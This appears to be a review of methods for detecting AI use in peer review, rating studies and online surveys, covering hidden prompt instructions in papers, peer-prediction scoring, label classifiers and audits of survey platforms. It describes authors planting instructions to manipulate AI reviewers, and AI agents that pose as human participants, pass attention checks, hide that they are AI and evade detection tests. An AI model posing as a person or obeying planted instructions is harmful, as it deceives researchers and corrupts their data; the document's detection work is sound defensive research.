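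Kim and colleagues also ran the text detector Pangram on 1,000 reviews by people who were willing to accept either policy and were randomly assigned to one. Pangram classified 52% of reviews under the ban as AI-written or mixed, compared with 65% under the permissive policy. Because the assignment was random, this difference is good evidence that a ban reduces AI use among expert reviewers. The 52% suggests that a good deal of AI use remains, though it may include permitted grammar correction, since Pangram often flags edited text.

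Hidden instructions are much better for identifying individual cases than for estimating how common AI use is. A flag share of 1.5% implies a true rate of 1.9% if the method catches 80% of AI use, but 15% if it catches only 10%. The 80% figure comes from a test of models, and nobody knows the detection rate for reviewers at work.

### Who made the judgement?

The two phrases in a submitted review show that a model read the paper and that some of the model's text ended up in the review, but not whether the model chose the score or only turned the reviewer's notes into prose. In the survey, 23% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used AI to expand notes into full text, and 15% said they had used it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited.

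Reviewers may not know whether AI influenced their judgment. One who had used it said in the survey that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". ICML avoided this question by enforcing a total ban on AI use, and said it was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions behind them.

The experiment rules out a large effect on conference averages, but AI use could still have substantially changed scores in the reviews where people used it. Reviewers assigned at random to the two policies gave the same papers almost identical scores, with an average difference of 0.002 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 points either way. But the policies changed the share of reviews with AI involvement by only about 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a score by half a point, the average scores under the two policies would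 differ by 0.065 points, which is within that interval.

### Objections from reviewers and authors

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also used hidden instructions in 2026, and several of its reviewers complained publicly. The instructions were to include phrases such as "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs" because submissions are confidential.

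Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected to "a trap that presumes bad faith" because reviewing depends on trust. ICML's organisers also appeal to trust, but they argue that reviewers damage it when they break a rule they agreed to. Their case is stronger than if they had imposed the ban on everyone, because nearly all the reviewers under it had said beforehand that they would accept it. Authors had also been promised a review without AI and could not check this themselves.

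A more practical problem is that reviewers may blame authors for hidden instructions they didn't plant. Auer noticed one in the first paper he reviewed, assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding another instruction in a second paper and reading about the practice online. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do plant such instructions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lists this as grounds for rejecting all of an author's papers, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was writing to reviewers who noticed the instructions and asking them not to penalise the papers, but this helps only if reviewers report what they saw.

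Sara Atito, another reviewer, said she found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply, because it requires the phrases to be drawn separately for each paper. Many people would also write "the claims of the paper" without being prompted. NeurIPS may have drawn and combined its phrases in a way that keeps false flags rare, but it declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective. Reviewers therefore can't check the method's accuracy from published figures, as they can with ICML, which published its error rate and the size of its dictionary.

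ICML's penalties also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Its papers averaged more than three authors, so most people who lost a paper had probably not written a flagged review. The organisers had warned before submissions opened that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their papers. This gave co-authors a reason to choose their reciprocal reviewer carefully, but they could not supervise confidential reviews. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a digest of a *Nature* news story, reports that one critic expected the rejections to demotivate reviewers and drive them to the policy that allows AI.

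Atito's main objection was that hidden instructions do not fix the deeper faults of peer review and put too much blame on reviewers, who are only its most visible part. The ICML survey partly supports her. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed an excessive workload, and submissions to ICML had nearly quadrupled in three years. Nihar Shah, who is not a neutral judge because he helped invent the method and led its use at ICML, replied that it is "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". Their positions are compatible, since a conference can reduce workloads and still check whether reviewers follow the rules.

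### Using the method in a rating study

The control on false flags transfers easily from peer review to rating studies, because it depends on the list of phrases and the random draw from it. Suppose a study collects 2,000 rationales and one honest rationale in ten contains a phrase from the list. The chance of at least one false flag is then at most 20% with 1,000 phrases on the list, and at most 0.2% with 100,000. At a rate of 0.2%, a flag is convincing even if very few raters use AI.

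The format of the items is a bigger obstacle. A paper is a long PDF, and a reviewer who wants a chatbot's help will usually upload the whole file. Many rating studies show two short answers on a web page, which leaves less text to hide an instruction in and makes raters more likely to notice it. Two odd phrases can also go unnoticed in a review of several hundred words, but an invented citation would stand out in a 20-word rationale about which chatbot was friendlier. If raters submit only a label, there is no text to search. The method therefore suits studies where experts assess long documents, such as reports or grant proposals. In a small test by Rao and colleagues on 52 proposals, GPT-4o included the planted citation 89% of the time.

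Researchers should test the instructions on the models that raters are likely to use, and repeat the test for each study. Some respondents to the ICML survey thought newer models had already made the method obsolete. Researchers must also keep a clean copy of every item, because if they later give the marked copies to an AI model as part of the evaluation, the hidden text could affect its answers.

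Consent needs more thought in rating studies than it did at ICML, because raters are often research participants and an ethics board may regard hidden text as deception. NeurIPS has an ethics board review its experiments on peer review, and uses consent forms where relevant. A rating study could state on its consent form that the materials contain checks for AI use, then explain the details afterwards. ICML still caught 506 people even though its use of hidden instructions was public for almost the whole review period, which suggests that such a notice would not make the method useless.

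Researchers running a rating study have no penalty equivalent to rejecting a reviewer's own paper. They can withhold a paid rater's fee, but they have little leverage over a volunteer. They can still exclude a flagged rating from the analysis, which harms nobody else and doesn't require proof of bad intent.

Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, could also cause false accusations. *Accessibility Guidelines*, from the accessible computing conference ASSETS, suggests testing a PDF by copying some of its text, because if the text can't be copied, a screen reader probably can't read it either. Screen readers evidently rely on the text stored in a file rather than its appearance, so they may read a hidden instruction aloud. A blind rater could reasonably think the instruction was part of the task and include the phrase. The random draw would not protect the rater, who would have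 heard which phrase to use.

There seem to be no reports of raters being wrongly flagged because a screen reader read them the hidden instructions. But some conference reviewers use screen readers, and ACM CUI's *Preparing your accessible PDF submission* asks authors to format their papers with these reviewers in mind. Researchers can test the marked items with a screen reader beforehand and offer a copy without the hidden instructions to anyone who uses one. Whoever checks the flags should also ask whether a rater uses a screen reader before accusing them.

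## Screening labels when there is no text

If a rater only clicks "A is better", there is no text to check, and the click looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice. Some raters may also leave out the text on purpose. Li, Tan and colleagues point out in *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) that a peer reviewer who uses AI can write "N/A" in the comment box and submit only the scores. In both cases, researchers have to look for patterns across many labels and raters.

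### Can a model pass as one of the raters?

The obvious way to screen labels is to check whether each rater agrees with the others. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini in groups of human raters and measured whether the group's agreement changed. They wanted to know when a model could stand in for a human rater, but the same test shows whether agreement would expose a model.

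The study used two existing datasets. In one, 19 people had rated films from 1 to 5. In the other, 43 Mechanical Turk workers had judged how true politicians' statements were on a three-point scale. Raters agreed very little on either task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.20 for the films and 0.10 for the statements.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two things are the same, so the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was smaller than a margin based on how much two separate groups of people differed. The model passed on the films (p = 0.004), where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It did not pass on the political statements (p = 0.155), although alpha rose only from 0.098 to 0.100.

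He et al. conclude that a model can replace people more easily in rating by preference than in checking facts. The evidence that people are harder to replace in checking facts is thin. Failing an equivalence test means only that the researchers couldn't rule out a difference. Even replacing a worker's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090, because one rater among 43 who barely agree has little influence on it. The researchers also derive a general rule that the effect of replacing one rater shrinks in proportion to the number of raters.

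So agreement would not have exposed the model in either group, but its choice of labels might have. On the political statements, it tended to avoid "true" and "false" and stay near the middle of the scale, which didn't match the workers' pattern.

### Scoring raters against their peers

Peer prediction methods score raters by how their answers relate to other raters' answers, without knowing the correct answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which proposed paying people according to how well their answers predict someone else's, so that honest work pays best as long as the others are honest too. The original version required the researcher to know beforehand how people's honest answers were related. Some later versions estimate this from the collected answers,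 if each rater labels many similar items.

Simple agreement is a poor score because raters can agree without looking at the items. If 5% of messages are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will agree with careful peers about 95% of the time. A method called correlated agreement corrects for this by adding credit when two raters agree on the same item and subtracting credit when one rater's label for an item matches the other's label for a different item. Agreement across different items can only be chance. The rater who always answers "not toxic" agrees with peers as often across different items as on the same item, and so scores zero.

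Correlated agreement doesn't work against raters who copy the same model. Suppose that raters answer yes or no, that a popular model says yes to half the items, and that honest raters give the model's answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that two honest raters agree 70% of the time, both on items where the model says yes and on items where it says no. Chance agreement is 50%, so an honest rater paired with an honest peer scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A rater who copies every answer from the model gets the same score when paired with an honest peer.

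Two copiers, however, agree on everything, so as a pair they score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If a fifth of the raters copy, the average copier scores 0.26, while the average honest rater still scores 0.20. Paying bonuses to the top scorers would therefore reward copying.

### Taking out the model's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the researcher have a model label the items too. Raters then earn credit only for agreement with their peers that the model's answer doesn't explain. The method works as follows:

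1. Have a model label the items and call its answer Z. Sort the items into groups with the same Z, such as all the comments that the model labelled toxic.
2. Take an item the rater has labelled, and pick at random a peer who labelled it too. Add a point if their labels agree.
3. Pick another item from the same group that this peer labelled. Subtract a point if the rater's label for the original item agrees with the peer's label for this one.
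4. Repeat this for all the rater's items, average the results within each group, and weight each group by its share of all items.

The expected score is therefore

Σ P(Z = z) × [P(agree on the same item, given z) − P(agree on different items, given z)],

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. With yes-or-no labels, agreeing normally means giving the same answer. On longer scales, two labels count as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce within the group. "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might then count as agreement.

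In the example, consider only the items where the model said yes. Honest raters say yes to 70% of them and no to 30%, so two honest raters would agree by chance

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. They actually agree on 70%, which gives a score of 0.12. A copier says yes to every item in the group. An honest peer says yes to 70% of them, so the copier agrees with the peer 70% of the time on the same item and 70% of the time on different ones, and scores zero. The items where the model said no give the same results.

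| Rater and peer | Score ignoring Z | Score given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater, honest peer | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12 |
| Copier, honest peer | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 |
| Copier, another copier | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Copiers still lower honest raters' scores, because an honest rater paired with a copier also scores zero. If a fifth of raters copy, honest raters' average score falls from 0.12 to about 0.10.

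Random variation can also hide the gap between honest work and copying. If an honest rater in this example labels 20 items and researchers compare each label with one peer's, the score will typically be off by about 0.10 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the gap. With 180 items, the typical error is about 0.03. The method can't screen individuals in a study where each person rates only a handful of items.

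### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the items are similar enough to pool, that the raters are roughly interchangeable, and that human judgement is the study's intended standard, as it is when people say which answer they prefer.

The crucial assumption is that, after Z is taken out, two honest raters still have more in common with each other than a copier has with an honest rater, and more than two copiers have with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, honest work earns a higher expected score than copying the model, guessing, or doing either on some of the items.

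To protect against every strategy, Z would have to account for almost everything a copier's labels share with the right answers and with other copiers' labels. The researchers tested this by having five models label every item three times. Two runs of the same model remained related even after they controlled for the third, so this stricter condition fails in practice.

The crucial assumption held in nearly every comparison when Z came from the copier's own model. The exception was GPT-4 on preferences, where two copiers had slightly more in common than two people did (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure). The method can still work there while copiers are a minority, because most of their peers are honest. If most raters copied GPT-4, the guarantee would no longer apply.

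### Tests on simulated cheaters

Real datasets don't record which raters cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated cheating by replacing some raters' labels in two existing datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and each worker judged 73 comments on average. The other dataset contained 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts had judged each comparison on a five-point scale, and each rater had judged about 180 comparisons.

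The researchers had up to a fifth of the raters copy one model's labels. Up to another fifth gave random labels, and up to a further fifth gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time and guessed on the rest.

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, they tried plain correlated agreement and expectation-maximisation, a standard method based on a 1979 paper. Expectation-maximisation estimates the correct answers from everyone's labels, uses those answers to estimate how often each rater errs, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

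On preferences, with cheaters copying GPT-4, the new method had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for correlated agreement and 0.68 for expectation-maximisation. The difference was larger in unfavourable mixes of cheaters. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the two older methods scored 0.43 or lower, so they ranked cheaters above honest raters more often than not. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77.

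The results for the other models are less one-sided. The table gives the average AUC for judgements of toxicity and for preferences.

| Model copied | Toxicity: correlated agreement | Toxicity: expectation-maximisation | Toxicity: new method | Preferences: correlated agreement | Preferences: expectation-maximisation | Preferences: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
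| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method was the best of the three on toxicity, whichever model the cheaters copied. On preferences, expectation-maximisation did at least as well as the new method for every model except GPT-4, probably because the weaker models' preferences were unlike people's, so raters who copied them stood out. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. All five models are now old, and raters who copy a current model are probably more like those who copied GPT-4 than those who copied the others.

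An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify accusing individuals. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. If one rater in ten cheated, slightly more than half of the flagged raters would be honest.

The AUC also covers all three kinds of cheater, so it doesn't show how well the method detects AI use specifically. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "honest" raters may have cheated. The preference labels come from Prolific workers in a dataset published in 2024, when AI use on the platform was already widely known.

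The researcher can use the model to label only some of the items. Labelling half of them was enough to beat plain correlated agreement in all but one combination of task and model, and a fifth could be enough where people and the model clearly differed.

### Guessing which model the raters used

A researcher usually doesn't know which chatbot a rater consulted. If Z comes from a different model, a copier's labels often remain related to honest raters' labels after Z is taken out, which raises the copier's score. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest computing the score several times, with Z from a different model each time, and keeping each rater's lowest score. A copier should get a low score with at least one of the models. This remained the most reliable method when cheaters chose at random between two models and the researcher had labels from both. A rater who used a third, quite different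 model could still go undetected.

Models may now be so alike that the choice of model matters less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These results are for questions with right answers, so they may not apply to judgments of taste.

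If they do carry over, they also weaken the argument by Zhang, Pang and colleagues that AI copying is less of a concern when every cheater uses a different model. Their reasoning is that such copiers have little in common, so older methods can pick them out as outliers. But copiers whose models make the same mistakes would agree with one another even if each used a different chatbot.

### Raters the score misjudges

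Partial copying is hard to detect. In the yes-or-no example, a rater who copies half the items and judges the rest honestly scores 0.06, halfway between the honest rater and the full copier. A careless rater who never used AI, or a careful one who got difficult items, could easily score the same. Raters who look at a model's suggestion before deciding probably fall in this range too, since those in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues moved strongly towards the suggestions.

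Some ways of combining a rater's own judgement with the model's can even raise the score. Zhang, Pang and colleagues describe raters who form their own view, consult the model, and answer yes if either judgement is yes. They construct a case in which two such raters outscore two honest ones. They consider such strategies complex and impractical, but this one seems quite natural in safety work, where a conscientious rater might mark an answer as harmful if either they or a chatbot spotted a problem.

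The opposite error is to mistake honest raters for copiers because they happen to judge like the model. Suppose one honest rater gives the model's answer 95% of the time instead of 70%, and peers share half of this rater's departures from it, as they do for the other honest raters. This rater scores 0.02, too close to a copier's zero for any study to tell them apart. The labels don't show whether the agreement came from copying or from similar judgement.

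This problem grows as models improve. If a model is right more often than people are, Z already contains most of the correct answers, and any further agreement among human raters may come from shared mistakes. On questions like the one about paracetamol, raters who gave the same correct answer as the model would earn little credit, while raters who shared a misconception about the dose would earn credit for agreeing with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore restrict the method to subjective questions and to tasks where human experts are still the standard.

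### Detectors trained on labels

Li and colleagues train a classifier, J-Detector, on labels known to come from people or from models. It combines the scores with features of the rated items, such as length, readability and polish. It exploits the biases of AI judges, which tend to favour longer and more complex answers.

Detection accuracy depends mostly on how much data each rater submits. For preferences between two answers, the detector's F1 was 64% for a single label, where guessing gives about 50%, and 85% for a batch of 16 labels from the same source. On a dataset with several scores for each answer, F1 was over 99% with batches of four. Keeping only one of the five scores in a set of conference reviews lowered F1 from 97% to 72%. Merging the steps of a preference scale, which removed information about how strong each preference was, lowered it from 73% to 58%. A study that asks for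 several scores on a fine scale is therefore easier to screen than one that asks only which answer is better.

Label screening has some of the same weaknesses. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, as were models whose answers people prefer. When the AI labels came from a mixture of models, F1 on one dataset fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The detector also needs human and AI labels for training. It was tested only on batches labeled entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but real raters may use AI for only some items.

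The researchers also asked a model to score the items and checked how closely a batch of labels matched its scores, but this detected AI use no better than guessing. A close match to one chatbot's answers is therefore poor evidence of AI use on its own, which supports the less direct method of comparing labels with those of peers.

When a study has some text, labels can supplement it. With only 60 training examples of conference reviews, a text detector reached 67% and J-Detector 64%, while the two together reached 75%. When the researchers deleted the text of 15% of the reviews in a larger set, adding the review scores raised detection from 91% to 99%.

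### From labels to written judgements

Peer prediction can also assess rationales by their content instead of their style. Lu and colleagues score a review by how much it helps a language model predict what another reviewer wrote about the same paper. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses a similar quantity. If *x* is the review being scored and *y* is the other review, the score for the pair is

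log P(*y*, given *x*) − log P(*y*).

A generic review hardly changes the prediction, so it scores close to zero. But a review that only repeats the abstract may still improve the prediction, because the other reviewer probably mentions the same topic. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried counting only what a review adds to a summary of the paper. They first had a model rewrite the reviews in a standard style, so that two reviewers wouldn't earn credit for sounding alike.

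Among ICLR reviews, those written by humans scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. Removing the summary increased the penalty for AI reviews. These are average differences for models that are now far out of date, and they don't show that the score can identify a particular reviewer who used AI.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues built a preliminary version of their method for text. GPT-4 scored each human review and an AI review of the same paper on 19 topics, such as novelty and clarity, giving 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for no comment. The researchers then removed whatever the human reviews shared with the AI review and compared what was left. In simulations with 500 papers from ICLR 2024, this separated cheaters from honest reviewers better than comparing the reviews directly. The original method's mathematical guarantees don't apply to this version, and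 the researchers say it has much room for improvement.

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify who contributed each point in a review, regardless of who wrote the sentence. They started with 12,660 human reviews, nearly all from before 2022, and had three models paraphrase them, expand a few of their criticisms into full reviews, or write new reviews from the paper alone. Classifiers identified the origin of a point with an F1 of about 90%. This fell to about 60% after the researchers rewrote the AI sentences to remove stylistic cues, so most of the apparent success had come from the wording.

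The human and AI points did differ in content. Of the AI points, 45% would have suited many papers in the field and 39% were already explicit in the paper. People used outside knowledge in 28% of their points, compared with 3% for AI. A rationale that uses outside knowledge is therefore better evidence of human thought than one that accurately describes the item. Many honest rationales will not use any, particularly when the items are two short chatbot answers about an everyday question.

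## AI agents posing as participants, and platform checks

The methods described so far check for AI use in work that a person submitted. An AI agent can also complete the whole study itself while posing as a person. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some cite a demonstration that an agent can pass ordinary survey checks, while others cite an audit that found hardly any agents on most platforms.

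### An agent that passes the usual checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in November 2025, Westwood used an AI agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model to answer survey questions in character. Westwood gave the agent a different invented identity for each run, including an age, income, education and home state, and repeated each main experiment 300 times.

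The best-known result is that the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, making 10 errors in 6,000 trials. Westwood took 20 checks from published research and gave each one to the agent 300 times.

The agent also hid that it was an AI. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It declined 98% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for AI but that most people can't do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. It was less convincing when asked for US state capitals. It named 75% of them, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

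Agents could bias results towards a study's hypothesis as well as add noise. When Westwood reran a published experiment on support for military strikes with an agent, it guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers supported the hypothesis more strongly than people's had. An agent in a rating study might guess which of two systems the researchers had built and favour it.

The 99.8% figure measures how well a model answers attention checks in character. It is weak evidence of whether an agent could get past a platform that monitors accounts and browsers, because Westwood, to save time, had the model generate most of the answers without operating a survey page. The figure also comes from only 20 questions, which he asked repeatedly. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, adds that Westwood never compared the agent with real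 participants, a limitation that Westwood's paper acknowledges. Westwood wrote that nobody could measure the number of agents exactly and that even a few could cause meaningful errors, but he did not claim that agents are common.

### Prolific's audit

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied how common AI agents are by screening 5,200 respondents with a check that Prolific had developed to detect automated browsing. Prolific funded the study, and Andrew Gordon works for the company.

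They first tried the check on respondents whose identity they knew. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. In the audit, it then flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. (The preprint's abstract counts 13 samples from ten platforms, and gives a range of 11 to 16% for Mechanical Turk.)

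The check made no errors in a group of 124, but its false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 2.4%, the check would have a 5% chance of flagging nobody in a group that size. The share it flagged at the 12 suppliers was below 2.4%, so all of those flags could be mistakes.

Agents are still rare despite this uncertainty, because any false flags would mean there were even fewer of them. The audit also suggests that the false-positive rate is below 2.4%, since at that rate the check would have flagged about 115 of 4,800 people, and it flagged fewer than 48. On Mechanical Turk, the same rate would explain only about ten of the 64 or so flags. But the people in the trial all had very high approval ratings on Prolific, and the check may make more mistakes with people whose computers are set up differently.

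Missed agents are a more serious problem for the audit. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, explains that the 125 agent surveys came from five agents that each completed the survey 25 times. Four used well-known commercial AI products, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. Catching one agent 25 times is little more informative than catching it five times. The five weren't a random sample of the agents in use, and nobody knows which agents dishonest participants would use. Even with a random sample, a check that missed 45% of agent types would have a one in twenty chance of catching all five.

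If all the flags at the 12 suppliers were correct and came to 1% of responses, the true share of responses from agents would still depend on the check's detection rate. It would be 1% if the check caught every agent, 2% if it caught half, and 10% if it caught a tenth. The audit is good evidence that agents like the five in the trial were rare, but it can't show how many agents of other kinds went undetected.

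### What the check flagged on Mechanical Turk

Gordon and his colleagues think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, programs that fill in forms without understanding them. Gordon told Retraction Watch that these responses showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty. For comparison, the team had three AI chatbots take the survey. The chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure and far better than the flagged responses.

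That argument is reasonable, but Prolific's own trial of the check gives some reason to doubt it. People answered paired questions consistently 85% of the time, while the agents' rates ranged from 27% to 91%. The agent Prolific built also failed a significant number of attention checks. A cheap or badly instructed agent could evidently give poor answers too.

Some of the flagged respondents may have been people. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by the psychologist Leib Litman, who found that many supposed bots on Mechanical Turk were people in other countries who knew little or no English and were trying to earn money. A researcher would want to exclude such responses whatever their source. The source matters mainly for judging whether AI agents are already posing as participants, and the 16% failure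 rate on this check among Mechanical Turk responses doesn't establish that they are.

### The dispute over interests and closed tools

Westwood told Retraction Watch that he declined an invitation to collaborate on the audit. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody can verify the results because the company has not made its check available to outside researchers.

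Prolific has a commercial interest in the audit. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, uses the audit to promote platforms that, like Prolific, recruit and manage their own participants. According to Bradley, a respondent who met a high quality threshold cost $8.26 on such platforms and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Two of the audit's seven authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific, and a third once advised it. The others told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them for their work on the study. The team registered its plan in advance, which limits how far anyone could adjust the analysis to suit Prolific but doesn't let outsiders examine the check.

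Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run his agent against the check. That test would be useful, but it would cover only one agent and would not measure false positives. A better test would have an outside team choose the agents and recruit human participants it had met in person, without Prolific knowing which participants were agents.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), a letter that Gordon co-wrote and the journal rejected, similarly objects that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't validate his central claims. This is only partly fair. According to a draft of his paper, Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a live survey, to prevent misuse. Others can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but not how well the complete agent works on a real survey page.

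The letter also distinguishes an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link from one that maintains its own platform account for months without human help. Westwood demonstrated something like the first. Gordon argues that the second would be hard to run and barely profitable, because platforms allow one account per person and ban those they catch. But a rater with a genuine account needs only the first kind, and can spoil a study with 20 raters without operating at scale.

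### An audit with open tests

A second audit, by university researchers, avoids several of these problems. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for AI into one survey and published their materials. They gave the survey to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They also ran it with three commercial agents and several agents that they or independent experts had designed to escape detection.

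Five of the tests worked well. They used typing patterns, tasks that are easier for AI than for people, two kinds of hidden instruction, and Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as a possible AI agent.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
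| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher than among people tested in person. The five tests caught every commercial agent running on ordinary instructions, so the usual correction for false positives puts the share of such agents at about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are better read as upper limits, because people at home can also fail the tests by looking up answers or pasting text, while the people tested in person had research assistants with them. The researchers also chose the five tests partly because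 these same 211 people rarely failed them, so the true false-positive rate is probably a little above 2.4%.

Mechanical Turk did much worse than the other platforms in both audits, but its rates differed widely between them. One likely reason is that the typing test flags some kinds of pasting, while Prolific's check tests for automated browsing. The second audit would then count some people using chatbots whom the first would pass. The problem will matter less to researchers starting out now, since Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

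The second audit showed that flagged respondents can shift a survey's result. They rated the use of AI on surveys as more ethical than others did, and removing them lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the 0.85 among people tested in person. But people who use chatbots on surveys would presumably give the same opinion, so this doesn't identify the flagged respondents as agents. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the audit, therefore go further than the data when they conclude that agents posing as people are already corrupting the surveys societies rely on.

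Six agents designed by experts who had not seen the survey were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, although its designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid only $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. They advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones, so that people who use agents can't anticipate them.

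This agent's cost is less of a deterrent when rating work pays well. The medical professionals who rated documents for *ERASER* earned about $13 each time, twice what the agent cost to run. Westwood put the cost of his much simpler agent at about five cents per survey, and AI prices are falling.

The tests were also less reliable when a person helped the agent. They detected OpenAI's browser agent Atlas in every unassisted run but in only two thirds of the assisted ones, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered the latter figure. In a rating study, a rater who steps in when the agent gets stuck is a more likely problem than many bots working independently.

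*Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) reports a smaller audit that the survey company Conjointly ran on its own suppliers. Conjointly gave five visual puzzles, such as altered optical illusions, that people usually solve and AI models often get wrong, to 200 respondents who had already passed its usual checks. Those checks had removed 109 others. To calculate how likely each respondent was to be a bot, Gasior first had to assume what share of respondents were bots. Assuming 5% gave eight suspected bots, and 25% gave 16.

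Many of the suspected bots had rushed through the survey, which Gasior takes as a sign that they were careless people. Excluding them, he puts the share of possible bots at no more than 2 to 3%, although his own counts leave four to ten respondents, or 2 to 5%. This method can't give a precise rate because the result depends so much on the starting assumption, but it too found no large number of agents.

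### What platforms offer

Prolific sells researchers two automated checks. One, released in May 2025, looks for people who use AI to answer free-text questions. The other, released in February 2026, looks for AI agents answering any type of question. The company has disclosed little about how either works. Gordon writes that the free-text check examines more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs, and that the agent check looks for non-human or automated environments.

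Prolific compared the agent check with other methods on the same five agents and its high-approval participants.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

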